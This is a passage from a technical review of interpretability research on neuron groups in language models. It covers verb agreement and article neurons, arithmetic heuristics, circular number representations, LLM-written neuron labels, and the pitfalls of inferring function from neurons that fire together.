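After "there", the verb usually agrees with a noun that comes later, so the model has to predict whether that noun will be plural. The example fits a group that selects between "is" and "are", but it also fits one that only promotes "are". Removing the group on prompts where "is" is correct would help distinguish these explanations. It should make "is" less likely if the group selects between the two verbs, but have little effect if the group only promotes "are".

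The plural group is easier to describe by what triggers it than by its effect. Without the group, the model continues as if the word were singular, and "leaders" fits naturally after "some NGO". After another plural noun, the group could affect a completely different word.

The trigger for "each other" is harder to specify. According to Shilov and colleagues, the group promotes "each" only when it will be part of that phrase. The description "promotes the word 'each'" would therefore be too broad, and new prompts should include sentences in which "each" begins a different phrase, such as "each farmer".

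"Closes parentheses" could mean recognising that a parenthesis is open or counting how many are open. The example in the table has only one open parenthesis, so it fits both meanings. Rai and colleagues tested prompts that needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses, with a separate token for each number. In CodeLlama-7b, 852 neurons favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for one of the four numbers. Six did so for two of the numbers, and none did so for three or all four.

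One of these six neurons had negative activations when the prompt needed one closing parenthesis and positive activations when it needed four. Its positive activations promoted both the token for three closing parentheses and the token for four, so other components had to help the model choose between them. The group in Llama might contain similar neurons, and testing it with different numbers of open parentheses would show how much counting it does.

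### Which functions are most common

Shilov and colleagues also classified the 5,281 groups that they found at a resolution of 256 and that passed on at least ten held-out prompts. The language model gpt-5.6-terra assigned each group one label from a human-written list. The table combines the labels into eight classes.

| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
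| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Groups at this resolution explained only 5.74% of all held-out prompts, so the grammar groups account for just under 1% of all prompts.

On average, a grammar group explained about seven times as many prompts as a group for a common phrase. This makes sense because articles and verb agreement occur far more often than any single fixed phrase. Coverage was also very uneven. Just ten groups, including the one for "an", covered about 1.5% of held-out prompts, roughly a quarter of what all groups at this resolution covered.

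Shilov and colleagues speculate that reserving neurons for one function uses up some of the network's capacity, and that this is worthwhile for frequent computations that need exact answers. But their method finds frequent behaviours more easily, so the results can't show whether rarer behaviours depend less on small groups.

The classes also differ in where their neurons are:

- Sub-word completion, which finishes words that have been split into several tokens, peaks in layer 0 and again around layers 15 to 17.
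- Retrieval and computation, which includes copying and arithmetic, peaks around layers 17 to 22.
- Grammar is more concentrated from layer 18 onwards.
- Suppressing or promoting particular tokens is concentrated in the last of the 30 layers searched.

Early layers would be a natural place to put split words together, and late layers to adjust individual tokens. But these are averages over many groups. The six "an" neurons are all in layers 2 to 14 and the plural neurons are in layers 0 to 6, well before most grammar neurons.

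### Labels written by a language model

Gpt-5.6-terra saw up to 100 prompts for each group, all of which the group had passed. Each example contained the last 200 characters of the prompt, the actual next token, and the model's three most likely tokens with and without the group. Showing the effect of removing the group is an advantage over describing neurons only from the texts that activate them. But Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may still be inaccurate or too broad, and the set-up gives several reasons to agree:

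- A name may appear more than 200 characters before the end of the prompt. The labelling model would then not see it, and could mistake copying for factual recall.
- A group may have a second function that is important on only 1% of its prompts. A random sample of 100 would miss it completely about 37% of the time.
- The instructions gave the expected frequency of two labels for groups with no clear pattern. They warned that finding these labels in more than about 10% of a batch would mean applying the criteria too loosely. But the model saw only one group per request, so it couldn't check a batch. The warning may have discouraged it from using these labels even when they were right.

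An earlier study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), found that plausible labels can be quite inaccurate. It tested 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, sampled from those with the best scores. Neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the texts on which they were active fitted the descriptions. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of how this section uses the terms.) One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

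The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten text excerpts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Five random excerpts are unlikely to contain "2001", so the description can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the output. For example, they used the prompts "The year after 2023 is" and "The year after 2000 is". If certain neurons encode the year, copying their activations from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "2001". On most of their tasks, which included verb tenses and capital cities, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activity closely matched the concept did much better, so the poor results were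 at least partly due to the descriptions. Even with these better-matched neurons, changing the output took hundreds of them.

This failure doesn't apply directly to the groups in Llama, which had already passed causal tests. But their labels can still be wrong or incomplete explanations of the effect.

Later work has improved automated descriptions without making them reliable. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave each neuron several descriptions and repeatedly revised them to match its activity. In four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron. Revision raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations from 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Since a single neuron can have several meanings, giving a whole group one label is risky.

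Descriptions are also hard to score. A common method uses a second language model to predict a neuron's activations from its description, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025). A high score may then reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the description. Comparing a description with a reference text doesn't solve the problem, because many neurons have no single correct description (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025). These methods also mostly test what activates a neuron, and descriptions of its effect on the output need a different kind of test (*Beyond Top Activations*, 2025).

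The causal tests could help check a group's description. Besides labels, Shilov and colleagues requested a description of each group's typical prompts, detailed enough for someone to write more of them. Running the causal tests on such new prompts would measure recall. Adding near misses, such as prompts ending in "a" for the "an" group, would show whether the description is too narrow. Finally, researchers should use the description to predict how removing the group will change the output, before anyone looks at the results.

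## Matching groups to heuristics for arithmetic and other tasks

Arithmetic is a good place to test whether a model can solve a task by adding up many heuristics, which are simple rules that each leave many possible answers open. Researchers can list every sum whose answer is even, or lies between 150 and 180, and check whether a neuron responds to those sums, whereas it can be hard to say exactly which texts fit a linguistic description.

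Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models such as Llama 3 8B do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit it. According to them, the model neither follows a general method such as column addition nor recalls memorised sums.

### How several rules single out one answer

The running example is 226 − 68 = 158. A neuron can respond to a property of the answer before the network has worked out the answer. Here, 226 and 68 are both even, so the answer must be even. Rounding gives 230 − 70 = 160, so the answer must be close to 160.

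Suppose four groups of neurons each have a rule, and each group adds 5 to the logit of every number from 0 to 999 that fits the group's rule. The four rules are that the number is from 150 to 180, has 5 as its tens digit, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and is even. The strictest rule fits 31 numbers and the loosest fits 500, but the only number that fits all four is 158.

| Rule removed | Numbers with the highest logit | Probability of 158 |
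|---|---|---|
| None | 158 | 0.90 |
| Even | 153, 158 | 0.45 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 158, 168, 178 | 0.26 |
| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 150, 152, 154, 156, 158 | 0.18 |
| Between 150 and 180 | 58, 158, 258 and so on up to 958 | 0.09 |

Each missing rule leads to its own kind of error. Without the rule for even numbers, the model would be as likely to answer 153 as 158.

The logits in this example are invented, but Nikankin and colleagues report rules of these types. They found a neuron in layer 24 that is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes the numbers in that range.

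### Finding and labelling the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues used prompts with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operators. To find the important neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured the effect by

$$E = \frac12\left[\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}-1\right) + \left(\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}-1\right)\right],$$

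where $r$ is the answer to the original prompt, $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Both terms measure relative changes. If the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the other answer rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the tiny rise counts for more than the large fall.

A simple classifier could not read the answer from the last token's residual stream until about layer 16. For each operator, the researchers therefore kept the 200 neurons with the largest average effect in each of the last 16 layers, 3,200 in total. Keeping these neurons active and setting the others in those layers to their average values preserved most of the model's performance.

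They then looked at when these neurons were active and defined five types of heuristic:

- **Range:** a number lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Modulo:** a number leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Pattern:** a number has certain digits, such as 5 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two numbers in the prompt are the same.
- **Multiple results:** the answer to a division is one of two to four particular numbers.

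The first three types can apply to either of the two numbers in the prompt or to the result. To match a neuron to a rule, Nikankin and colleagues:

1. list all the prompts that fit the rule, and call their number $k$;
2. record the neuron's activation on every prompt and, for rules about the result, multiply it by how strongly the neuron's output weights promote the right answer;
3. take the $k$ prompts with the highest values;
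4. assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of these prompts fit it.

A neuron can match several rules, and 91% of the selected neurons matched at least one. The 60% threshold is much stricter for rules that fit few prompts. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on this number would still reach about 50%. If a rule fits one prompt in twenty, a neuron unrelated to the rule would reach only 5%. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold after estimating false matches by hand. A comparison with shuffled activations would show how much of the 91% arises by chance.

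### Removing the heuristics

In one ablation test, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons that matched a rule, then compared accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which the model normally completed correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and usually fell less on the others. They say it didn't fall further because some neurons respond to only some of the prompts that fit their rule, and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

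In another test, they listed the rules that fit a particular prompt and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules didn't fit the prompt. They repeated the test on versions of Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, saved during training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer left almost no correct answers in any version, so the model seems to have relied on such neurons from an early stage.

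These tests show that the labels help predict which neurons matter for which sums. But neurons whose rules fit a prompt also tend to be more active on it, and removing an active neuron usually does more damage than removing an inactive one. A stricter control would remove the most active of the 3,200 neurons on each prompt, regardless of their labels. If that did as much damage, the labels would add little beyond knowing which neurons were active.

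### Addition by numbers on circles

Feucht and colleagues give a more orderly account of the 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. When asked "what month is six months after August?", Llama appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Earlier research had found that language models represent months as points on a circle, so a model could instead answer by moving six places round the circle.

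The evidence comes from Feucht and colleagues, who copied part of the residual stream between prompts. When they copied the part that carries the answer to "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the sum behind the month question in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but copying them produced different numbers, so the model had not yet converted them into months.

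The model represents the sum as positions on several circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period $T$, the sum $s$ has the angle $360° \times s/T$. The sums 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so they are easy to confuse there, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The sums 14 and 24 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model needs the circles with longer periods to distinguish them.

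The 28 neurons fall into clusters, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 cluster has similar activations for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and its output weights write to the period-10 circle. The contributions of the whole cluster add up to a vector that points to the position on the circle, which no single neuron gives.

Gated neurons multiply two terms, which suits this task because

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

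Each of the two numbers has an angle, and a neuron can contribute to the angle of their sum by multiplying a value that depends on one number by a value that depends on the other. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons roughly followed this pattern. In one of them, the gate term responded to starting hours that are multiples of five, and the input term responded to offsets such as 6 and 11. In plain addition, both terms responded to both numbers in every neuron.

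Feucht and colleagues tested the neurons by changing activations only in layer 18. The table shows accuracy. The questions about hours, months and weekdays cover offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
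| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |

Reversing the signs of the neurons' activations did more damage than removing the neurons, as expected if positive and negative values represent opposite positions on a circle. Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, from 95.2% to 50.0% on one question about weekdays.

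The account fits weekdays less well. The model seems to number them with a shift of about four, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand why. They also didn't study how later layers turn a sum into a month, or test subtraction, multiplication or division.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

For addition, the two accounts partly describe the same thing. A neuron with period 2 distinguishes even sums from odd ones, and one with period 10 responds to the last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would call these modulo and pattern heuristics. They accept that models represent numbers on circles but regard this as only part of the mechanism.

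Nikankin and colleagues dropped all modulo rules with divisors of 16 or more because no neuron matched them, whereas Feucht and colleagues report neurons with periods 20, 50 and 100. The labelling method may explain this apparent disagreement. If a neuron's activation follows a smooth wave with period 20, it is still about 95% of its maximum one step from the peak. The prompts that activate the neuron most would then include several neighbouring remainders, so it would probably miss the 60% threshold for any single remainder.

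The neuron counts are not directly comparable either, because Feucht and colleagues kept 28 neurons in one layer and left all the other layers intact, while Nikankin and colleagues restricted 16 layers at once. Nikankin and colleagues also covered four operators and numbers up to 300, while Feucht and colleagues used sums of numbers up to 100.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of independent rules. This doesn't fit layer 18 well, because the neurons in a cluster jointly produce one position, and the clusters write in perpendicular directions. The clusters are also used in questions about months, so they are more general than rules learned for sums written in digits. But 28 neurons can't account for the whole calculation. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 31 that is active when a sum is in the 250s and promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. Layer 18 may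 compute the sum, and later neurons like this one may help convert it into a token.

Applying the matching procedure to the 28 neurons would test how far the accounts agree. Counting how many of the 28 are among the 200 most important neurons in their layer would also be useful.

### The same sums in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether heuristic neurons keep their roles when the same calculation appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. For each format, they used gradients to select 2,000 candidate neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, then ranked them by the effect of replacing each neuron's activation with its value on another prompt.

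The top neurons for the three formats overlapped most when about 50 to 100 were kept per layer, and less when more were kept. The most important neurons are therefore more likely to be shared than lower-ranked ones. Removing the shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the neurons shared among the top 100 to 500 per layer preserved nearly normal performance, with attention and the first 16 layers left unchanged.

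To compare roles, they labelled the shared neurons separately in each format and grouped the labels into families, such as "result modulo" and "operand range". A neuron can belong to several families. It is an exact match if it has the same families in all three formats. Its pairwise overlap is the number of families two formats share, divided by the number found in either. For example, a neuron labelled "result modulo" and "result pattern" in one format but only "result modulo" in another has an overlap of 0.5.

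| Operator | Exact match | Exact match after shuffling labels | Average pairwise overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

On average, 30.6% of neurons matched exactly and the pairwise overlap was 0.75. Both are well above chance, although shuffled labels still had an overlap of 0.57 for multiplication. The overlap figures are also less certain because another table in the paper gives 0.70 for addition and 0.49 for division, with no explanation for the difference.

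The families are broad, so a neuron could respond to multiples of 3 in symbols and multiples of 5 in code and still stay in the "result modulo" family. The results therefore support the idea that many neurons keep the same general role, but they don't show that each neuron keeps the same rule.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors, compared with almost none when they copied the activations of random neurons. For multiplication, it corrected 80% to 85%.

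They conclude that the errors come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment does not fully support this. The successful run used the same numbers, so its late neurons would already carry the right answer, and copying their activations may just transfer that answer. The result shows that the formats represent answers in compatible ways. But the original error could have arisen earlier, for example when the model picked out the numbers in a word problem, and that step may use different neurons in each format.

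### Number groups found without choosing a task

The studies above began with arithmetic prompts, but Shilov and colleagues searched mostly ordinary text and still found number groups. One, labeled as an addition group, has eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. They tested it on a passage that reports 43 active cases and continues "(40 at the border and". The model predicts "three" next with a probability of 88%, but without the group it predicts "four" with a probability of 65%. The passage calls for subtraction, so the group may be involved in more than addition.

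The 42-neuron multiplication group is in layers 18 to 21. After "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x", the model gives "47" a probability close to 100%. Without the group, its top prediction is "43", at 51%. Both wrong answers are close to the right ones, so other neurons may still supply the approximate size of the answer. However, these are single examples, and establishing a pattern of errors would take many more.

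The addition group is in the same part of the network as the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied, and the gradient scores ranked many of those neurons highly on arithmetic prompts. But neurons can contribute to the same computation without firing together. Feucht and colleagues describe two neurons in the period-2 cluster, one active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. They are never active on the same sum, so they would seldom both be among the five highest-scoring neurons in their layer. A co-occurrence graph would therefore be unlikely to link them directly, although they belong to the same mechanism. Feucht and colleagues could group them because they also compared what the neurons write to the residual stream.

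This may be one reason why the search found a group of eight rather than 28. Another is that no prompt could select more than five neurons from layer 18. Allowing groups to overlap wouldn't link neurons that don't fire together, but also comparing output weights could.

### Groups that stand for successive steps

In the worked subtraction, all the rules contribute to the answer in parallel. The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas seems to require the model to identify Texas first and then its capital. Arora and colleagues used this question to repeat, with neurons, a case study that Lindsey and colleagues did with learned features in 2025. They got similar results without training any extra network.

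As described earlier, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name another state's capital. If the model relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, suppressing those neurons might make "Austin" less likely, but we would have little reason to expect a different capital to replace it.

Researchers could test the order of the steps directly by replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California and recording the later neurons. The "say Austin" neurons should become less active, while the "say a capital" neurons should hardly change. Suppressing "say Austin" shouldn't affect the "Texas" neurons in earlier layers.

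Arithmetic about months has a similar intermediate step: the model computes a sum, such as 14, before converting it to a month, in this case February. Feucht and colleagues copied that sum into another task and got the expected answer, which is strong evidence that computing it is a separate step. A group found by co-activation could include neurons from both steps, because the same questions need both. Matching the whole group to a single heuristic would then hide the order in which the neurons work.

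### From rules to whole skills

Other researchers have looked for neurons behind much broader abilities. In 2022, Wang, Wen and colleagues introduced the term "skill neurons" in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They adapted a model to classification tasks by training a short prompt, and found neurons whose activations predicted the right label. Disturbing these neurons lowered performance on the task, so they also helped produce the answer.

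A year later, in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues divided MLP neurons into groups called experts and found that neurons specialised in the same function tended to fall into the same expert. Disturbing an expert affected the corresponding function. The division into experts also settled earlier in training than the roles of individual neurons.

In *Unraveling the Cognitive Patterns of Large Language Models through Module Communities* (2025), Bhandari, Chen and Gao asked whether such groups match human categories of skill. Their modules are blocks of a model's weights, much larger than single neurons. They built a network that links cognitive skills, the datasets that require them and the modules that matter for those datasets, then divided the modules into communities. The communities had different mixes of skills but lacked the clear specialisation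 found in some brains, so we can't simply call one the model's "language" or "reasoning" part. Bhandari and colleagues compare the pattern to the more distributed organisation of bird and small mammal brains.

The categories may be part of the problem. "Coding" and "translation" describe what people want from a model, and each requires many operations that other tasks also need. For example, both depend on copying names from earlier in the text. Labels such as "programming", for the module that Yu and colleagues described, are also weak because they are based only on which texts activate the neurons.

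### Why "mathematics" is a weaker label than a heuristic

The arithmetic results show that a skill label can fit neurons poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each pair of operators. On average, only 54% of the neurons important for at least one operator in a pair were important for both. The label "mathematics" is therefore too broad for many of these neurons. It also leaves out some of what the addition neurons do, since they help to answer questions about the calendar.

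Even when the label "mathematics" fits a group, it predicts little more than a fall in mathematical performance when the group is removed. A heuristic can predict which wrong answers will become more likely. For example, when Feucht and colleagues removed only the two period-2 neurons, the model's probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, which are odd when the right answer is even and even when it is odd.

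Knowing the steps can also help explain errors that occur without any intervention. If the model first adds and then converts the sum, questions with sums above 12 need an extra step, whereas if it moved around a circle of months, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other move. The model answered every question correctly for sums up to 12, such as four months after January. Accuracy was 68.1% for sums from 13 to 24 and 30.8% for sums from 25 to 36.

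Feucht and colleagues found that many of these errors arise after the model has added correctly, when later layers convert the sum into an answer. They copied the internal sum from month questions that the model had answered wrongly into addition prompts, and the sum was right in 63% of these interventions. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could reach 30 and still name the wrong month. Improving the model's addition wouldn't correct such errors.

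Heuristics don't yet predict errors this well for arithmetic in general. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected there would be too few. But those neurons' combined effect on the right answer's logit was slightly smaller. Knowing which rules fit a sum is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will fail. A stronger test would add up what the neurons contribute to every possible answer and check whether the totals predict the wrong number the model gives.

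## What firing together does not establish

A group of neurons can fire together on exactly the prompts that fit a rule without carrying out that rule. Going from "these neurons fire together" to "these neurons perform function F" takes five separate claims:

1. The neurons are active on the same inputs more often than chance would produce.
2. They take part in the same computation.
3. What they write changes the model's prediction.
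4. The change depends on F and not on something that usually accompanies F.
5. The group performs F on other inputs too, and does nothing else.

A record of activity supports only the first claim, even after correcting for how often each neuron appears. The other four claims can all be false when the first is true.

### A shared input without a shared computation

Suppose neuron A in layer 3 and neuron B in layer 9 both read a direction in the residual stream that marks text as French. Both have activation 2 on French tokens and 0 elsewhere. A adds 3 to the logit of "le", and B adds 1 to the logit of a French quotation mark. Their activity matches perfectly, but B doesn't read anything that A writes, and they affect different tokens.

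Removing A and recording B would expose this, because B's activation would stay at 2. Researchers can also compare removing both neurons with removing each one. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines the interaction between neurons $i$ and $j$ as

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in the right answer's lead over a chosen alternative, measured in logits. The interaction is zero here, since A has the same effect with or without B. But it would also be zero for two neurons that independently raise the same logit, so researchers need to check which tokens each neuron affects.

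### Neurons that cancel each other

Now suppose that "cat" and "dog" are the only candidates for the next token, and that the rest of the network makes the logit for "cat" 1 higher than the logit for "dog". Neuron A adds 4 to this difference and neuron B subtracts 4.

| Neurons removed | Lead of "cat" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.73 |
| A | −3 | 0.05 |
| B | 5 | 0.99 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.73 |

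If attribution scores use absolute values, A and B both score about 1.1 and could easily end up in the same group. Each looks important when removed alone, but removing both changes nothing, so the group fails the necessity test.

The pair may still have a function. If A is more active than B on some other prompts, the pair writes the difference between their activations. The model could use this difference to compare two quantities. Testing prompts on which the two activations differ would show whether the difference matters.

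### One function, but never active together

A model might use one neuron to choose "is" after singular nouns and another to choose "are" after plural ones. Suppose each is among the important neurons on 20,000 of a million prompts, but never on the same prompt. Chance would give 400 shared prompts, so their z-score is about −20. A graph that keeps only high positive scores would not link them. The same thing happens to the two neurons for odd and even sums that Feucht and colleagues found.

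Causal tests on the plural neuron don't reveal its singular counterpart. The plural neuron can pass every test on plural prompts, and someone might correctly describe it as promoting "are" without noticing that it is part of a larger mechanism. Comparing output weights would help, because the singular neuron raises "is" and lowers "are", while the plural neuron does the opposite. A strongly negative z-score could also be a clue, but it isn't enough on its own, since neurons for French and for Python code would also rarely fire together.

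### Predicting a topic without affecting the output

Suppose ten neurons are active only in texts about cooking, but write in a direction that no later part of the network uses. A classifier could use these neurons to recognise cooking texts, yet removing them would not change the network's output. The modules of Yu and colleagues could include many such neurons, because the evidence for the modules is how well they predict a text's category.

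Such predictions may be possible even in an untrained network, because each token still enters as its own fixed vector. Neurons whose random input weights happen to point towards the vector for "cat" will tend to be active together when the word occurs. They look like a group of cat detectors, although the network has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper collects similar results from AI models. One example uses 300 film reviews and BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several patterns of activity correlated with whether a review was positive,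 and a simple classifier could predict this from the activity better than chance.

Correcting for the number of comparisons would probably remove the correlations, but it doesn't help when an effect is well above chance and just as large in an untrained network. Running the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights shows whether this is the case. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem for scores of how interpretable learned features are.

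Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used this control while looking for neurons that respond to parts of the Python language, such as "for" loops. He compared prompts containing a loop with prompts containing the word "for" in another role, such as in a comment. In an untrained copy of the model OpenCoder-1.5B, a classifier reading one layer's hidden neurons distinguished the two kinds of prompt with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

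For each part of the language, Wilam also selected the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly, once for each of two separately generated sets of prompts. In the untrained network, the two selections shared 28% of their neurons, compared with 5% expected by chance. At the first training checkpoint, they shared 84%. Finding the same neurons twice is therefore weak evidence of a learned function unless the overlap is much higher than in an untrained network.

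Comparison with an untrained model matters less for groups that pass a necessity test. An untrained language model gives all tokens similar probabilities, so removing a few neurons probably couldn't change the prediction enough to pass. But running Shilov and colleagues' method on an untrained Llama would show how many communities the graph produces when the model has no learned functions.

### Necessary, but for what?

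Yavuz found a group of neurons that passed several causal checks but seemed to have nothing to do with the content of the questions. He gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". He then selected 12 neurons, from two layers, whose removal had a large effect.

Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the right option's lead by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it. The effect was similar on reworded questions, and the lead fell by 24% on ten new ones. These results don't establish that the neurons help to retrieve capitals, because replacing their activations with values from other capital questions made almost no difference. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The right option's lead depended partly on these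 neurons being active, but they carried no detectable information about which capital was right.

The replacement values have to come from an input on which F would give a different result. For Shilov and colleagues' "an" group, values from prompts ending in "a" would be better than values from another prompt ending in "an", on which the group should behave similarly. Using the values from "a" prompts should shift the prediction towards words that begin with a consonant sound. A general background signal is unlikely for this group anyway, since it passed almost only on prompts ending in "an".

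In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a 1970s chip whose design is completely known, while it ran three video games. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games. A transistor is just a switch and has no function specific to a game, so it would be misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might. They also applied nonnegative matrix factorisation to the transistors' activity, and some of the resulting patterns matched known signals such as the chip's clock. They argued that these methods can find real structure without explaining how the chip processes information, and that collecting more data wouldn't solve this.

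Work on language models has answered part of this criticism. Researchers now remove groups as well as single neurons, test whether a group is sufficient, and look for functions much narrower than a whole task. They can also test an explanation by using it to predict a specific new output. When Feucht and colleagues took the sum the model had computed for a question about months and copied it into an addition prompt, the model usually gave that sum. This is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, which many kinds of damage could cause. But Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the chip's design, and Llama has no such design.

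### What remains after the causal tests

Passing the necessity and sufficiency tests rules out a cancelling pair and a group that only predicts a topic. It does not show how the group works or where else it matters.

Firing together does not establish whether neurons work side by side or in a chain. In the toy network at the start of the report, A and B are necessary and sufficient together in both cases. Shilov and colleagues expect some of their groups to contain successive steps and others to contain neurons that repeatedly write in the same direction. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the earlier neurons and recording the later ones.

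**The role of attention.** Suppose an attention head copies a file name to the last token, and a group of neurons raises the logit of whichever name the head copies. The group can pass both tests even though attention selected the name, because attention runs as usual in both. Replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt containing another file name would test for this. If the model then gives the other name, the group only amplifies the name that attention supplies.

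Intervening only at the last token does not change any preparatory computation at earlier tokens, such as the two numbers in "2+5=". Repeating the intervention at those tokens would show how much the answer depends on that computation.

Neurons firing together on one corpus does not establish what the group does on other data. Suppose a group helps to predict words in both recipes and chess reports, but the corpus contains no chess. Every available example then fits the description "recipes", including held-out prompts from the same corpus.

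In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each of several datasets. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to represent something else. One reason is that each dataset covers only part of the range of inputs that a model can represent. The researchers recommended checking a neuron's description on several datasets.

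Wilam measured how much the choice of prompts can change neuron responses. He generated prompts with known proportions of properties such as length, nesting and surrounding code, then calculated how the results would change under different proportions. For a typical part of the language, changing the proportions altered the pattern of neuron responses 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts with the same proportions.

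He also found that single neurons often responded to many parts of the language. The group of neurons that responded most strongly to "for" in an ordinary loop shared only about a quarter of its members with the group for "for" in a comprehension, a compact loop inside an expression. A label such as "the 'for' neurons" would therefore cover partly different groups, and many of the neurons in them also respond to other constructs.

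Causal tests reduce this illusion because they measure a group's effects instead of relying on its strongest examples. They don't remove it when all the prompts come from the same sources, as in Shilov and colleagues' main experiment.

### Is there only one such group?

Another group of neurons might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. In that network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right output when run alone. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

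These counts probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit only had to be sufficient, so adding a harmless connection to one could produce another valid circuit. Networks trained on several tasks also had fewer explanations, so large language models might be less ambiguous. But the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, from a median of 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

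Exhaustive searches aren't possible in large models, so researchers compare the circuits that different searches find. They usually measure overlap as the intersection over union of the circuits' connections.

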